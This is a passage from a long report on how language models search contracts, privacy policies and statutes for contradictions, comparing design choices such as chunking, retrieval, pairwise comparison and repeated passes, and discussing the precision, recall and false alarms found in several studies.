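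This is weak evidence that separate checks work better. LegalOn tested its own product, a model did the scoring, and lawyers validated only a sample of the judgments. The product also has specialist legal training, which could explain its lead. A fairer comparison would give the other models one item at a time too. Even then, the test would compare a contract with a list, not one clause with another.

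### Counting the pairs

A contract with *n* clauses contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so one with 300 clauses contains 44,850. Doubling the number of clauses roughly quadruples the number of pairs. The table shows six ways to search them.

| Design | What the model reads at one time | Model calls for 300 clauses | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | The whole contract | 1 | A pair that the model passes over |
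| Chunking | One of ten pieces, each with 30 clauses | 10 | A pair split between two pieces |
| Retrieval | A clause and one of its five closest matches | Up to 1,500 | A counterpart in different words |
| All pairs | Two clauses | 44,850 | A conflict that depends on a third clause |
| Grouping | Two clauses from one of 15 subjects, each with 20 clauses | 2,850 | A clause filed under another subject |
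| Repeated passes | The whole contract, several times | About 3 to 5 | A conflict that the model misses every time |

The experiments below each compare only some of these designs, on different documents, so they don't provide an overall ranking.

### One prompt over the whole document

The simplest design is to give the model the whole contract and ask it to list the contradictions. This takes little compute because the model reads the text only once. The model can compare any two clauses, but this design doesn't ensure that it compares every pair.

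*ContraVis* (Sante, Lima et al., 2026) tested this design on four CUAD contracts of 15 to 55 pages, each with five planted contradictions. The model, apparently GPT-4.1, found three of the five in each of the two shorter contracts but only one in each of the two longer ones.

In an earlier experiment, *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025) gave models a whole set of separate documents at once and asked whether anything in the set conflicted. They rejected comparing the documents pair by pair as too slow and expensive, since even 20 documents make 190 pairs. Claude 3 Sonnet, told to reason step by step, had 95% precision but only 57% recall. Conflicts inside a single document are closer to those in a contract, and it recognized only 45% of them, compared with 83% of conflicts between two documents.

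These models are long out of date, and Gokul and colleagues did not run the pairwise version, so their results do not show how much using a single prompt reduced recall. The results do cast doubt on the idea that models miss conflicts in long contracts because the conflicting passages are too far apart. Most of the models they tested did about as well, or slightly better, when the conflicting documents were far apart in the set. A long contract also contains many more pairs of clauses, which may matter more than distance.

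### Chunking

Chunking means splitting a document into pieces that the model reads separately. It is necessary when a document is longer than the model can take in at once, and it gives the model less text to search each time.

If a system puts clauses 1 to 5 of the sample agreement in one piece and clauses 6 to 10 in the next, the model reads "30 days" in one call and "45 days" in another. Neither piece contains a contradiction, so the model can analyze both correctly and still miss the conflict.

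Splitting a long contract into pieces would separate most pairs of clauses. A contract of 300 clauses has 44,850 pairs. If it is split into ten pieces of 30 clauses, only 10 × 435 = 4,350 pairs, less than 10% of the total, are within the same piece.

Developers often repeat some text at each cut. The method in *LLMs for LLMs* (2025), which answers questions about long legal documents, splits them into pieces of uniform size and repeats text to restore the context lost at the cuts. It doesn't divide documents by content, partly because legal sections refer to one another so often. Repetition helps when the conflicting clauses are close together. If the second piece of the sample agreement began at clause 3, it would contain both payment periods. But if the second payment period were in clause 250, no reasonable overlap would reach it.

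Splitting a document into larger pieces separates fewer conflicting pairs, and *A Survey of Long-Document Retrieval in the PLM and LLM Era* (2025) recommends larger pieces for tasks that need wide context. If the whole document fits in the model's context window, there may be no reason to split it. *ChunkRank* (2026), a paper on splitting text for language models, compared split documents with whole ones using Claude Haiku 4.5. Reading the whole document worked better on questions that required facts from several passages, and there was no statistically detectable difference on questions that one passage could answer.

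Finding a contradiction always requires at least two passages, so the second result is more relevant. However, the researchers deliberately split short documents, averaging about 1,300 tokens, into 256-token pieces, and they warn against treating the result as a general comparison.

A system can also keep the pieces but have the model read every combination of two. Ten pieces make 45 combinations, which together contain every pair of clauses in the contract. The model reads each clause nine times, a moderate amount of extra work, and searches 60 clauses per call instead of 300. It can still overlook a conflicting pair that it has read.

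### Reading with a running summary

Another remedy is to have the model take notes as it reads. At clause 3, it would note that invoices fall due after 30 days. At clause 7, it would compare the 45 days there with the 30 days in its notes, even if clause 3 was no longer in its input.

Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, tested this method on scientific papers with planted errors. OpenAIReview, an open-source program from the Chicago Human+AI Lab, splits a paper into passages of up to about 8,000 characters. The model receives each passage with the five before it, the two after it and a running summary of definitions, equations and claims. A second call updates the summary, and a final call merges duplicate comments.

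The table shows GPT-5.5's recall on 24 papers, with a single prompt and with the running summary.

| Kind of planted error | One prompt | Running summary | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental design or analysis | 67.0% | 85.2% | 18.2 |
| False claim | 67.0% | 83.3% | 16.3 |
| Faulty reasoning | 60.0% | 70.0% | 10.0 |
| Small change to a formula or number | 45.8% | 47.3% | 1.5 |
| All | 59.8% | 71.6% | 11.8 |

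The summary helped most with errors that a reader detects by comparing passages, which is encouraging for contract review. It made little difference for small changes to formulas, which are usually visible within a single equation. A weaker model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, gained more overall, rising from 31.0% to 55.8%.

But OpenAIReview also made many more comments. In a separate study of weaker conference papers, GPT-5.5 averaged 22 comments per paper with OpenAIReview and 7 with a single prompt. Nguyen and colleagues did not measure how many of the comments on the altered papers were correct, so the higher recall may have come with lower precision. Running two expensive models on 74 papers cost $177 with OpenAIReview, about six and a half times the $27 for the single prompt. Three of the four researchers work at the University of Chicago, where the lab that built OpenAIReview is based, so the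 test was not independent.

The experiment also included a program called coarse, which reviews each section in a separate model call, adds an overview and then edits the combined comments. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, it found 20.7% of the planted errors, fewer than the single prompt. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that coarse reports only a few high-priority problems, but this does not fit their other study, where coarse with the same model made about 19 comments per weaker paper and the single prompt made about 5. Coarse may have missed some errors because it read the sections separately, or its editing step may have removed correct comments.

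In a contract, the summary is a likely source of missed conflicts. OpenAIReview limits it to 4,000 tokens or a tenth of the document's length, whichever is greater. For a contract with 300 clauses of 100 words each, that leaves about ten words per clause. If the summary keeps "invoices due in 30 days" but leaves out the exception for disputed invoices, the model could also report a conflict that the exception resolves.

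### Retrieving likely counterparts

A system can take each clause in turn and search the contract for others that might conflict with it, instead of reading the whole contract at once. If the search returns the five closest matches for each of 300 clauses, the model compares at most 1,500 pairs, about 3% of all possible pairs.

The detector that Mantravadi and colleagues built for LegalWiz works this way:

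1. Discard bullet points, numbers and sentences of fewer than ten words.
2. Turn each remaining sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and keep up to five sentences with the most similar embeddings.
3. Run a small entailment model on each pair.
4. Send the pairs labelled as contradictions, along with those on which the small model is unsure, to GPT-4o and ask whether both statements can be true.
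5. If the two models disagree, accept the answer of the more confident one.

The expensive model therefore checks only a small fraction of the pairs. But each filter can remove a real conflict, and no later step can restore it. For example, "Each invoice falls due 30 days after its date" has nine words, so the first step would discard both clause 3 and clause 7. The length rule probably removes many headings and fragments, but short sentences are common in well-drafted contracts.

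With that rule removed, the search would find this pair easily, because the two clauses differ by only one number. The pair would be harder to find if clause 7 read "The Supplier grants the Customer one and a half months' credit". A keyword search for "invoice", "due" and "date" would match none of those words. Embeddings can connect different words with similar meanings, but the similarity might still be too low for the pair to reach the comparison step.

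In *ACORD*, Wang, Zubkov and colleagues (2025) measured how well different search methods find relevant contract clauses. They wrote 114 queries, such as "termination for convenience", and had lawyers rate how well clauses from about 450 contracts matched each query. The table shows the share of the first five results that the lawyers considered relevant, adjusted for queries with few relevant clauses.

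| Search method | Relevant results among the first five |
|---|---|
| Keywords | 51% |
| OpenAI's large embedding model | 59% |
| Keywords, with GPT-4o reordering the first 100 results | 81% |

The strongest systems found clauses about the "sale of substantially all assets" for the query "change of control", although the two phrases share no important words. Yet several systems returned nothing relevant in their first five results for "as-is clause", a query that people found easy and that a plain search for the phrase would have answered. Longer queries worked better, which is a good sign for conflict checking, where the query is a whole clause.

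The results don't show how often a search would find a contradictory clause. The lawyers rated how useful clauses were as models for drafting, and the set leaves out payment terms, so it contains nothing like clauses 3 and 7. GPT-4o is also an old model now, but a newer one would share a limitation that affects the 81%. GPT-4o could reorder only the 100 clauses that the keyword search had found, so a clause missing from that list could not reach the top five.

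### Following references as well as similarity

A cross-reference is sometimes a better guide than shared wording, because the drafter has marked the two clauses as related. Sante and colleagues used both in a program that links two paragraphs when one cites the other's number or their embeddings are similar enough. The program then gives the model the paragraphs and their links, including every cited paragraph and up to five similar ones.

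On the four contracts described earlier, the program found 15 of the 20 planted contradictions, while the single prompt found 8. The program also made 13 reports that didn't match a planted contradiction, compared with 6 for the single prompt, so the share that did match was about the same (54% and 57%). In the two longest contracts, the program found seven of the ten planted contradictions and the single prompt found two. Each contract cost between $0.21 and $0.82 to check.

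The result probably overstates the advantage, because the researchers used the same kind of links to create the contradictions. They picked the paragraphs with the most connections, showed GPT-4.1 the paragraphs linked to them and asked it to write a contradiction, so the planted conflicts were likely to be where the program would look. A conflict between two clauses that do not cite each other and share little wording would be a harder test. Twenty planted errors are also too few to measure the difference precisely.

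A lawyer who tried the program pointed out that it sometimes reported a rule and its exception as a contradiction. A link shows that two clauses are related, but not whether one modifies the other.

### Comparing all pairs

The only way to make sure that a model considers every pair of clauses is to ask about each pair separately. In a contract with 300 clauses, the model would read each clause 299 times. If reading the contract once costs 10 cents, reading the clauses for every pair would cost about $30, and repeating the instructions in each call would add to that. Wang and colleagues put the prevailing rate for a US attorney at $550 an hour, so $30 would pay for about three minutes of an attorney's time.

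False alarms would cost much more. If the model wrongly reported a conflict in 1% of the pairs, the lawyer would receive about 450 false reports. At five minutes each, checking them would take more than 37 hours and cost about $20,000. A system that checks every pair therefore needs a far lower false alarm rate than one that compares a few hundred.

A smaller model can first select which pairs to check. *Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2025) describes a system that scores every pair of clauses in a contract for how closely they are related and keeps those above a cutoff. The system uses the selected clauses to help rewrite provisions, not to find contradictions, but the same step could supply pairs to a conflict checker. Because the small model reads both clauses together, it may detect a connection that a comparison of separate embeddings misses,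 although the cutoff can still exclude a real conflict.

Even a complete pairwise search misses conflicts that appear only when three provisions are read together, such as the one between the minimum claim, the 1% cap and the price in Khoja and colleagues' share purchase agreement. Comparing every set of three clauses in a 300-clause contract would take 4,455,100 calls. A more practical approach is to include the definitions, the main figures and any clause that sets the order of precedence with every pair. Another option is to translate the contract into formal logic, as ContractCheck does, so that many provisions can be tested together.

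### Grouping clauses by subject

Sorting clauses under headings such as payment, termination and liability reduces the number of comparisons, because the model then compares only clauses under the same heading. If 300 clauses fall into 15 groups of 20, each group has 190 pairs, so the model compares 2,850 pairs, about 6% of the number it would compare without grouping. VeriSpec, a system for checking model specifications, also groups rules before comparing them.

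Unlike an embedding search, grouping clauses by topic does not depend directly on how similar two sentences are. If a model correctly interprets "falls due" and "one and a half months' credit", it should put both clauses under payment, where they would be compared despite their different wording.

Grouping clauses by heading can miss a conflict when a clause belongs under two headings. Clause 12 of the sample agreement concerns both payment and disputes. If a system files it only under disputes, the model never compares it with clause 3. This does no harm here, because the words "notwithstanding clause 3" make the two clauses compatible. Without those words, the clauses might conflict, and the system would miss it.

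Allowing two headings per clause reduces this risk, but it doubles the average group to 40 clauses and raises the total to 11,700 pairs, about a quarter of all possible pairs. Real groups would vary in size, and a large one could add thousands of pairs. Definitions and ranking clauses should probably go into every group, since they can affect any subject.

### Repeated passes with merged results

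A system can also search the same document several times and combine the findings. How much this helps depends on what changes between passes.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, compared several methods on general documents, not contracts. In one test, they joined documents in pairs. Each combined text had two planted inconsistent sentences and averaged 76 sentences. They tried using one prompt, asking the same question repeatedly and merging the answers, and asking the model to review its own answer.

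In their own method, redact-and-retry, the model quotes the sentences it flags as inconsistent, and a program deletes them and gives the model the remaining text. This repeats until the model flags nothing more. A final call can then filter the collected sentences. The table gives the results for GPT-4o. The last column covers only the texts in which GPT-4o correctly reported an inconsistency.

| Method | Found both planted sentences | Planted sentences found | Average number of sentences quoted |
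|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 0% | 35% | 2.0 |
| Repeated prompt, merged | 5% | 39% | 3.2 |
| Model reviews its answer | 0% | 32% | 2.0 |
| Redact-and-retry | 35% | 58% | 7.9 |
| Redact-and-retry, then filter | 5% | 38% | 2.5 |

With one prompt, GPT-4o typically quoted two sentences, enough to show one contradiction, and stopped. Repeating the prompt added little, probably because the model kept finding the same contradiction. Deleting what it had already found made it look elsewhere in the text.

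The filter then removed most of the benefit by discarding about a third of the planted sentences that the earlier passes had found. One likely reason is that the filter's prompt contains only the list of quoted sentences, not the document. If the list includes clause 7 but not the conflicting clause 3, nothing on the list contradicts clause 7, so even an accurate filter would remove it. A better filter would receive each reported pair with the surrounding text.

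Deleting text can also hide a conflict. If a model wrongly reports on its first pass through the sample agreement that clause 12 contradicts clause 3, the program deletes both clauses. Clause 7 then contains the only payment period left, so the model can't find the real contradiction on its next pass. Keeping the text and telling the model which pairs it has already reported would be safer, although Tan and colleagues did not test that version.

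GPT-4o and Llama 3.2, the two models they used, are old, and newer models may be less likely to stop after one contradiction. Using different models is another way to vary the passes. When Nguyen and colleagues combined the findings of six models, each using the running summary, recall on the planted errors rose to 83.3%, from 71.6% for GPT-5.5 alone. The combined list also contained every model's false alarms.

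## How many of the reported conflicts are real?

In a long document, most of the conflicts a model reports usually aren't genuine, so someone has to decide which ones are. Often the model has found two provisions that look incompatible but has missed the passage or rule of interpretation that reconciles them.

### What reconciles two provisions

The clearest way to reconcile two provisions is to state which one prevails. Drafters put "notwithstanding" in the provision that prevails, as in clause 12 of the sample agreement, or "subject to" in the one that gives way. Clause 3 of the sample doesn't mention the exception in clause 12. Beginning clause 3 with "Subject to clause 12" would have the same effect but make the exception easier for a reviewer to find.

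These phrases stop working when drafters overuse them. If two clauses each apply "notwithstanding anything else in this agreement", neither has priority over the other.

An order-of-precedence clause ranks whole parts of a contract, for example by making the main agreement prevail over the schedules. That would settle a clash between clause 3 and a payment date in a schedule, but not the clash between clauses 3 and 7, which are both in the main agreement.

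Other apparent conflicts are not real because the two provisions concern different people, times or subjects. In one pair that Ichida and Meneguzzi tested, a company must notify another when it considers that a "Triggering Event" has occurred, and must not notify the other company of "any regular event". The company can follow both provisions unless a triggering event is also a regular one. Their model still scored the pair 0.98 for contradiction, and the dataset lists it as a conflict.

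Research on privacy policies shows how common such mistakes are. PolicyLint, a program from 2019, looks for one sentence in which a company says it collects or shares some kind of data and another in which it denies doing so. It reported contradictions in 14.2% of 11,430 app policies, according to *Privacy Washing*. In *PoliGraph* (2022), a paper on a later program, researchers checked 86 of PolicyLint's reports by hand and rejected 79. A company may, for example, collect personal data to provide a service but not for advertising, or from users in general but not from children.

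PoliGraph then compared the purpose, the people and the action in each pair of statements. Of 1,566 pairs taken from PolicyLint's reports, 211 still seemed to conflict, and a manual check confirmed only 53, or 25%. Most of the remaining errors came from differences in wording that the program could not represent. In one example, a company does not collect personal data when someone visits its site but does when someone signs up.

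### Rules of interpretation and their limits

When a document has no reconciling passage, lawyers apply general rules. A specific provision prevails over a general one, a later provision over an earlier one, and a higher-ranking provision over a lower one. These are presumptions about what the parties or the legislature meant, so clear wording can override them.

The first rule is the most useful for contracts. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of US contract law, gives specific terms more weight than general language, and separately negotiated terms more weight than standard ones. But sometimes each provision is more specific in a different way. Suppose one clause allows 60 days to pay invoices above $100,000 and another allows 15 days to pay for urgent work. An urgent job that costs $200,000 falls under both, and the rule doesn't settle which deadline applies.

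The second rule suits statutes and contract amendments, where a later text suggests a change of mind. It doesn't help with a newly signed contract, because all the clauses take effect together. An older rule for deeds can even favor the clause that appears first. In *Forbes v Git* (1922), the Privy Council, then the highest court of appeal for much of the British Empire, held that courts should reject a later clause that completely destroys an obligation in an earlier one, but should read the two together if the later clause only qualifies the obligation.

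Under the third rule, a constitution prevails over a statute, and a statute over the regulations made under it. A contract's clauses all have the same rank unless the contract ranks them.

The rules can also give opposite results. In *Morton v. Mancari* (1974), the US Supreme Court considered an older law that gave Native Americans preference for jobs in the Bureau of Indian Affairs, and a newer general ban on racial discrimination in federal employment. Under the later-provision rule, the ban would have prevailed, but the court upheld the preference because it was more specific.

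The conflict between clauses 3 and 7 of the sample agreement is genuine. None of the three rules resolves it, because both clauses cover every invoice and have the same date and rank. The rule for deeds might favor clause 3, but this is doubtful because clause 7 changes the payment date without destroying the obligation to pay. Even if a court could choose clause 3, the parties would still want to know about the problem before signing, because they may have intended 45 days.

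Clauses 3 and 12 do not conflict, because clause 12 applies "notwithstanding clause 3". The relation between clauses 7 and 12 is less clear, because clause 12 doesn't mention clause 7. On day 50, a disputed invoice is overdue under clause 7, while clause 12 lets the Customer withhold payment. Clause 12 probably prevails because it covers only disputed invoices and is therefore more specific. But the Supplier could argue that the drafter meant clause 7 to apply in full, since clause 12 names clause 3 and not clause 7. This is an apparent conflict, but the drafter should still fix the wording.

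### Why false alarms outnumber real conflicts

Genuine conflicts are rare among the pairs in a document, so even a small error rate produces mostly false alarms. When a model compares all 44,850 pairs in the 300-clause contract, a 1% false-alarm rate produces about 448 false reports. If the contract has five genuine conflicts and the model finds them all:

- precision = 5 / (5 + 448) ≈ 1.1%

The model correctly classifies 99% of the harmless pairs, but only about one in 91 of the conflicts it reports is real. The table shows how precision changes with the false-alarm rate.

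| False-alarm rate | False reports | Precision, if the model finds all five conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 448 | 1.1% |
| 0.1% | 45 | 10% |
| 0.01% | 4 or 5 | 53% |
| 0.001% | 0 or 1 | 92% |

For half of its reports to be real, the model can make a false report on only about one harmless pair in 9,000. A small test cannot show that a model is this accurate. A model that makes false reports on 1% of harmless pairs has about a 5% chance of making none on 300 pairs, so a perfect score on 300 pairs rules out that rate with only about 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 0.01% with the same confidence would take a perfect score on about 30,000 pairs.

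Comparing only the pairs of clauses that a search retrieves would reduce computation but may remove few of the false alarms. A model is unlikely to report a contradiction between a confidentiality clause and a payment clause, so most false alarms probably come from clauses on the same subject, which are the ones a search retrieves. If errors were spread evenly across all pairs, a system that retrieved 1,500 likely pairs would make only 15 false reports, but the actual number is probably higher.

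### The privacy-policy study

Precision is also low when a model reads a whole document at once. Roy Choudhury and colleagues found this when they tested models on CLAUSE, but some of the unmatched reports may have described real errors. Aryal, Saha and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem in *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* by checking every report by hand.

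The study used the privacy policies of ten popular apps, including ChatGPT, TikTok and WhatsApp, which total about 52,600 words. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded, each searched the policies with two prompts, a simple one that asked for contradictions and a detailed one that also defined them. Two researchers judged whether each reported contradiction was real and counted borderline cases as false.

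| System | Reported | Confirmed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, simple prompt | 35 | 6 | 17.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, detailed prompt | 28 | 7 | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.2, simple prompt | 44 | 4 | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.2, detailed prompt | 19 | 5 | 26.3% |
| PolicyLint | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| PoliGraph | 0 | 0 | – |

All five of PolicyLint's reports came from the policy of the clothing retailer Shein. PoliGraph only filters PolicyLint's output, so it could not have found anything that PolicyLint missed.

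Definitions seem to have prevented some false alarms. With the simple prompt, a model reported a contradiction in WhatsApp's policy because an Irish company provides the service to European users and an American one answers privacy questions. The two companies have different roles, and the detailed prompt did not produce this false alarm.

The study's totals do not quite agree. The text gives 18 confirmed contradictions out of 120 reported, but the table shows 22 out of 126 across four combinations of model and prompt. The text also gives an average of 31.25 reports per combination, which implies a total of 125.

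Duplicates explain the difference between 18 and 22. Of the 18 conflicts, 15 were each found by only one combination, and the other three were found by two or three combinations. If two of those three were found twice and the third three times, the total is 15 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 22. Merging duplicates may also explain the 120, though Aryal and colleagues don't say so, and the 31.25 is probably a small arithmetic error. In any case, only 15% to 17% of the reported conflicts were real.

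The lack of overlap also suggests low recall. No combination found more than seven of the 18 contradictions, and the policies probably contain others that none of them found.

Aryal and colleagues repeated the test with the standing instructions in a separate message and concluded that the results were much the same. But with the simple prompt, GPT-5.2's confirmed reports rose from 4 out of 44 to 10 out of 51. In another test, when they added a worked example to the detailed prompt, GPT-5.2's confirmed reports doubled from 5 to 10, but its total reports rose from 19 to 43. Precision fell slightly, from 26% to 23%, so a tester who looked only at precision would have missed the increase in real contradictions found.

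### How to judge a report

One way to reduce false alarms is to make the model prove each conflict before reporting it. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, require this of VeriSpec, and when they dropped the requirement, human reviewers confirmed only 3 of 221 reports. A similar procedure for contracts and statutes would have five steps:

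1. **Quote both passages.** Include the whole provision, and have a program check that the words are in the document.
2. **State a witness situation.** This is a concrete case in which the two provisions clash. For clauses 3 and 7, it could be an invoice still unpaid after 40 days, which is overdue only under clause 3.
3. **Show that both provisions apply.** Check the parties, dates, subject and conditions, and the meaning of any defined terms. Then explain why nobody can follow both, or what remains uncertain for someone who tries.
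4. **Search for a reconciling passage.** Look for exceptions, for other provisions that mention either clause by number, and for order-of-precedence clauses, amendments and transitional rules. If there is nothing, consider the rules of interpretation.
5. **Have a person decide.** Ideally, two people judge the report separately and then discuss any disagreement.

A model can do the first four steps, but a person should repeat the search in the fourth, because models often get it wrong. A report that only states that nothing resolves the conflict is weak evidence, so it's better if the model lists the passages it considered and explains why each one doesn't resolve it.

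The whole provision matters in the first step because a shortened quotation can leave out an exception. Aryal and colleagues checked 1,504 sentences the models had quoted as evidence. Depending on the model and prompt, 92% to 98% closely matched the policy. Most of the rest were sentences the models had shortened or joined together, not invented text.

Sante and colleagues leave the final decision to lawyers, who mark each report as a true contradiction, a false one, or an exception or refinement. The third choice is useful because an exception may be harmless in law but still confusing to read, as with clauses 7 and 12. An "unclear" option would also help, since the answer may depend on what the parties intended. The program also shows a confidence score from 0 to 100, but the model generates this score itself and nobody has checked it against lawyers' decisions. A reviewer could use it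 to decide which reports to read first, but not to discard any.

### Reviewers disagree about what is genuine

Even careful reviewers do not always agree. Aryal and colleagues' two reviewers gave the same verdict on 90.28% of reports, which sounds high. But most reports were false, so two people who each confirmed about 17% of them at random would still agree about 72% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

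- kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On these assumptions, the reviewers' kappa is about 0.66. They initially disagreed on roughly 12 of the 126 reports, which is a lot compared with the 22 they eventually confirmed. If they ended up rejecting all 12, a more lenient reviewer who accepted those reports would have put precision at about 27% instead of 17%.

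Some disagreements come from the definition of a contradiction. The instruction in the detailed prompt was to find cases where a company says it collects a broad category of data but denies collecting a specific item in that category. Lawyers would often read this as a general rule with an exception.

Other disagreements are about what a provision covers. TikTok says in its policy that it doesn't share personal information for "cross-context behavioral advertising", which uses people's activity on other sites and apps. Elsewhere in the policy, it says it shares information with service providers and business partners for purposes that include advertising. Aryal and colleagues counted this as a contradiction because the second statement might include behavioral advertising. But if TikTok shares the information only for other kinds of advertising, both statements are true. A reviewer would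 need to find out which kinds of advertising the second statement covers.

*Privacy Washing* uses an even broader definition, counting a promise and a practice as contradictory if the practice undermines the impression the promise gives, even when both statements are true. In one example, Microsoft promises to use personal data in the least identifiable form necessary, but stores some data with unique identifiers. A customer might reasonably feel misled. But Microsoft can do both if the identifiers are necessary, so this is not a genuine conflict in the sense used here.

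Three language models judged the pairs in that study, and two had to agree before a pair counted as a contradiction. Their agreement, measured with a multi-judge version of kappa, was 0.48 on policies from 2026 and 0.57 on policies from 2015. The author also read all 111 contradictions that the models confirmed and found none that were clearly wrong. However, he knew the models' verdicts, and no independent privacy lawyers checked the results, so the study's precision is unknown.

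### The risk of strict filtering

When most reports are false, stricter filtering can remove many of them, but it can also remove real conflicts. *Privacy Washing* provides unusually detailed evidence of this. Its program found 95,585 pairs of promises and practices in the policies of 123 companies. It first removed pairs that concerned different actors, different uses of data or an exception stated in the promise, and then pairs whose wording was not similar enough. An entailment model screened the rest. Only 293 pairs reached the three judges, who confirmed 32.

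Those 293 pairs accidentally included 30 from an earlier run, made before the program had its filter for exceptions. The filter would have discarded all 30. The judges initially confirmed eight of them (27%), compared with 25 of the other 263 (10%), so the filter was discarding pairs that the judges were more likely to accept than the rest.

This result could mean that the filter treated the mere mention of an exception as resolving the conflict, or that the judges missed valid exceptions. The sample is small, and there is no way to tell which explanation is right without human experts.

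The similarity filter also had a large effect. In a second run with different models, the share of companies with at least one confirmed contradiction rose from 13% to 20% when the judges also reviewed pairs with less similar wording. If those verdicts are right, the filter had removed every contradiction for some companies.

A filter may also discard a real conflict if it relies on the ordinary meaning of a word that the law defines more broadly. PoliGraph treated "share" and "sell" as different actions, so it did not count a policy as contradictory if the company shared data with third parties but promised not to sell it. But in a 2022 settlement with the cosmetics retailer Sephora, the California Attorney General treated sharing data with advertising partners as a sale under the state's privacy law. Differences between actions such as these were a reason for dismissing about 40% of PolicyLint's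 pairs, and many of those dismissals were probably right.

Sante and colleagues argue for accepting more false alarms because a missed contradiction is a hidden legal risk, while an extra report takes limited time to check. That makes sense for the two to four unmatched reports their program made per contract, but not for 448.

A safer approach is to keep the pairs that each filter removes and have a lawyer check some of them. Conflicts are so rare that a random sample of the discarded pairs would probably contain none, so the lawyer should start with pairs that the model first reported as conflicts and then dismissed because of an exception. If the exception doesn't cover the witness situation, the filter has removed a real conflict.

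## What has been found when models review legislation?

There is much less evidence on legislation than on contracts. A Greek project and a study of the US tax code both used models to look for contradictions in statutes, but neither shows what share of the actual contradictions a model would find. Governments have used AI to review far more text, mainly to find outdated or repeated rules.

### Why is a statute harder to check than a contract?

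The most obvious difference between legislation and contracts is size. *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025) puts the United States Code at about 32 million words and San Francisco's municipal code and resolutions at about 16 million. Divided into 200-word provisions, the San Francisco text would have 80,000 provisions and about 3.2 billion pairs, compared with 44,850 pairs in a 300-clause contract. A model that falsely reported a conflict in one pair in 100,000 would still produce about 32,000 false alarms on the San Francisco text.

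Some subsections also make little sense on their own because they continue a sentence that begins in a parent provision, as Stanford RegLab's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains. A term's definition can also be in another Act. If a housing Act gives "tenant" the meaning it has in a tax Act, an amendment to the tax Act can change who the housing Act covers without changing the housing Act's text.

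Legislatures amend laws constantly, and the laws refer to one another. *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law*, the Greek project, counted 24,360 links between laws in 1,660 documents published from 2019 to 2025, or about 15 per document. At each link, a change to one law can create a defect in the other, even though nobody edited it.

Legislatures leave details to ministers and agencies, so some of the rules are not in the statute. One article of a Greek labour law leaves its conditions and procedure to a ministerial decision due within six months, and the decision had not appeared when the researchers looked. A reader who has only the law can't tell whether the details are missing or somewhere else. Virginia's regulations incorporate 476 outside documents, and 42% of these have no link, according to the Virginia Office of Regulatory Management's *End of Administration Report* (2026).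 Some of the 476 documents are under copyright, so a model may have no access to them.

More than one legislature can also regulate the same activity. San Francisco's code requires anyone working on a public works contract to be a citizen, which Surani and colleagues think probably violates a federal ban on citizenship discrimination. A model that read only the city's code could easily miss this conflict.

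Finally, a court may have settled a conflict without changing the text. In *Morton v. Mancari*, the Supreme Court upheld the hiring preference despite the later ban on discrimination. A model that read only the two statutes could report a conflict that lawyers consider settled.

### The Greek pipeline

The Greek researchers chose laws that politicians were arguing about. Their pipeline has four main steps:

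1. Download the transcripts of 233 parliamentary sessions from 2025.
2. Search the transcripts for references to laws, which produced 534 different citations.
3. Download the official texts of the 20 laws mentioned most often.
4. Ask Llama 3.3, an older open-weight model from Meta, to list every ambiguity in each law and put it in one of four categories.

The model made 312 reports, or about 16 per law.

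| Category | Share of reports | Example from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Vague terminology | 45% | An authority must take "appropriate measures" in a "reasonable timeframe" |
| Executive delegation | 25% | A future ministerial decision will set the details |
| Circular references | 18% | A paragraph of an older law applies as modified by article 18 of the new one |
| Contradictory clauses | 12% | Nobody may work more than eight hours a day, but employer and employee can agree on up to five more |

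Vague wording and delegation are often deliberate, so about 70% of the reports may not describe drafting errors. The examples in the other two categories are doubtful. The rule on working hours has a broad exception that may weaken the protection, but an employer can comply with both sentences, so this is only an apparent conflict as this report uses the term. The reference to article 18 may not be circular, because on the quoted wording a reader goes to the older law, then to article 18, and can stop there.

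The model also read less text than "20 laws" suggests. The published prompt includes only the first 15,000 characters of each law, so the model received at most 300,000 characters in total, one law at a time. With that prompt, it could not compare two laws, or an early article with one after the cutoff. The delegation example is hard to reconcile with this limit because it comes from article 67 of the labour law. For article 67 to begin before the cutoff, the 66 articles before it would have to average fewer than 230 characters each.

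The researchers ran the prompt three times on five of the laws, and each category's share of the reports varied by at most three percentage points. The mix of reports was therefore stable, but this doesn't show that the reports were correct, and no legal expert had validated them when the paper appeared.

A simple search for 59 stock phrases and patterns found 214 problems in the same 20 laws. It agreed with the model on more than 70% of the vague and delegated provisions, so a language model may add little there. The researchers attribute most of the model's extra reports to circular references and contradictions, the two categories they are less confident about.

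After looking through the output, they predicted that the model would mistake some conventional phrases for vague ones, miss circular references that span two documents, and misread transitional provisions as contradictions. Suppose an Act raises a notice period from 30 days to 60 but keeps 30 days for leases signed before 1 January. The two periods apply to different leases, but a model that overlooks the date could report a conflict.

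These are predictions, not measured errors. The researchers plan to have two legal practitioners judge 50 of the reports, including 12 or 13 contradictions. That would be a useful start, but with so few contradictions, the estimate of precision would be rough. If six of 12 were real, the 95% interval would run from about 25% to 75%.

### A known inconsistency in the US tax code

In *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency*, Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz (2025) gave GPT-4o one section of the Internal Revenue Code that contains an inconsistency the tax scholar Sarah Lawsky had already described.

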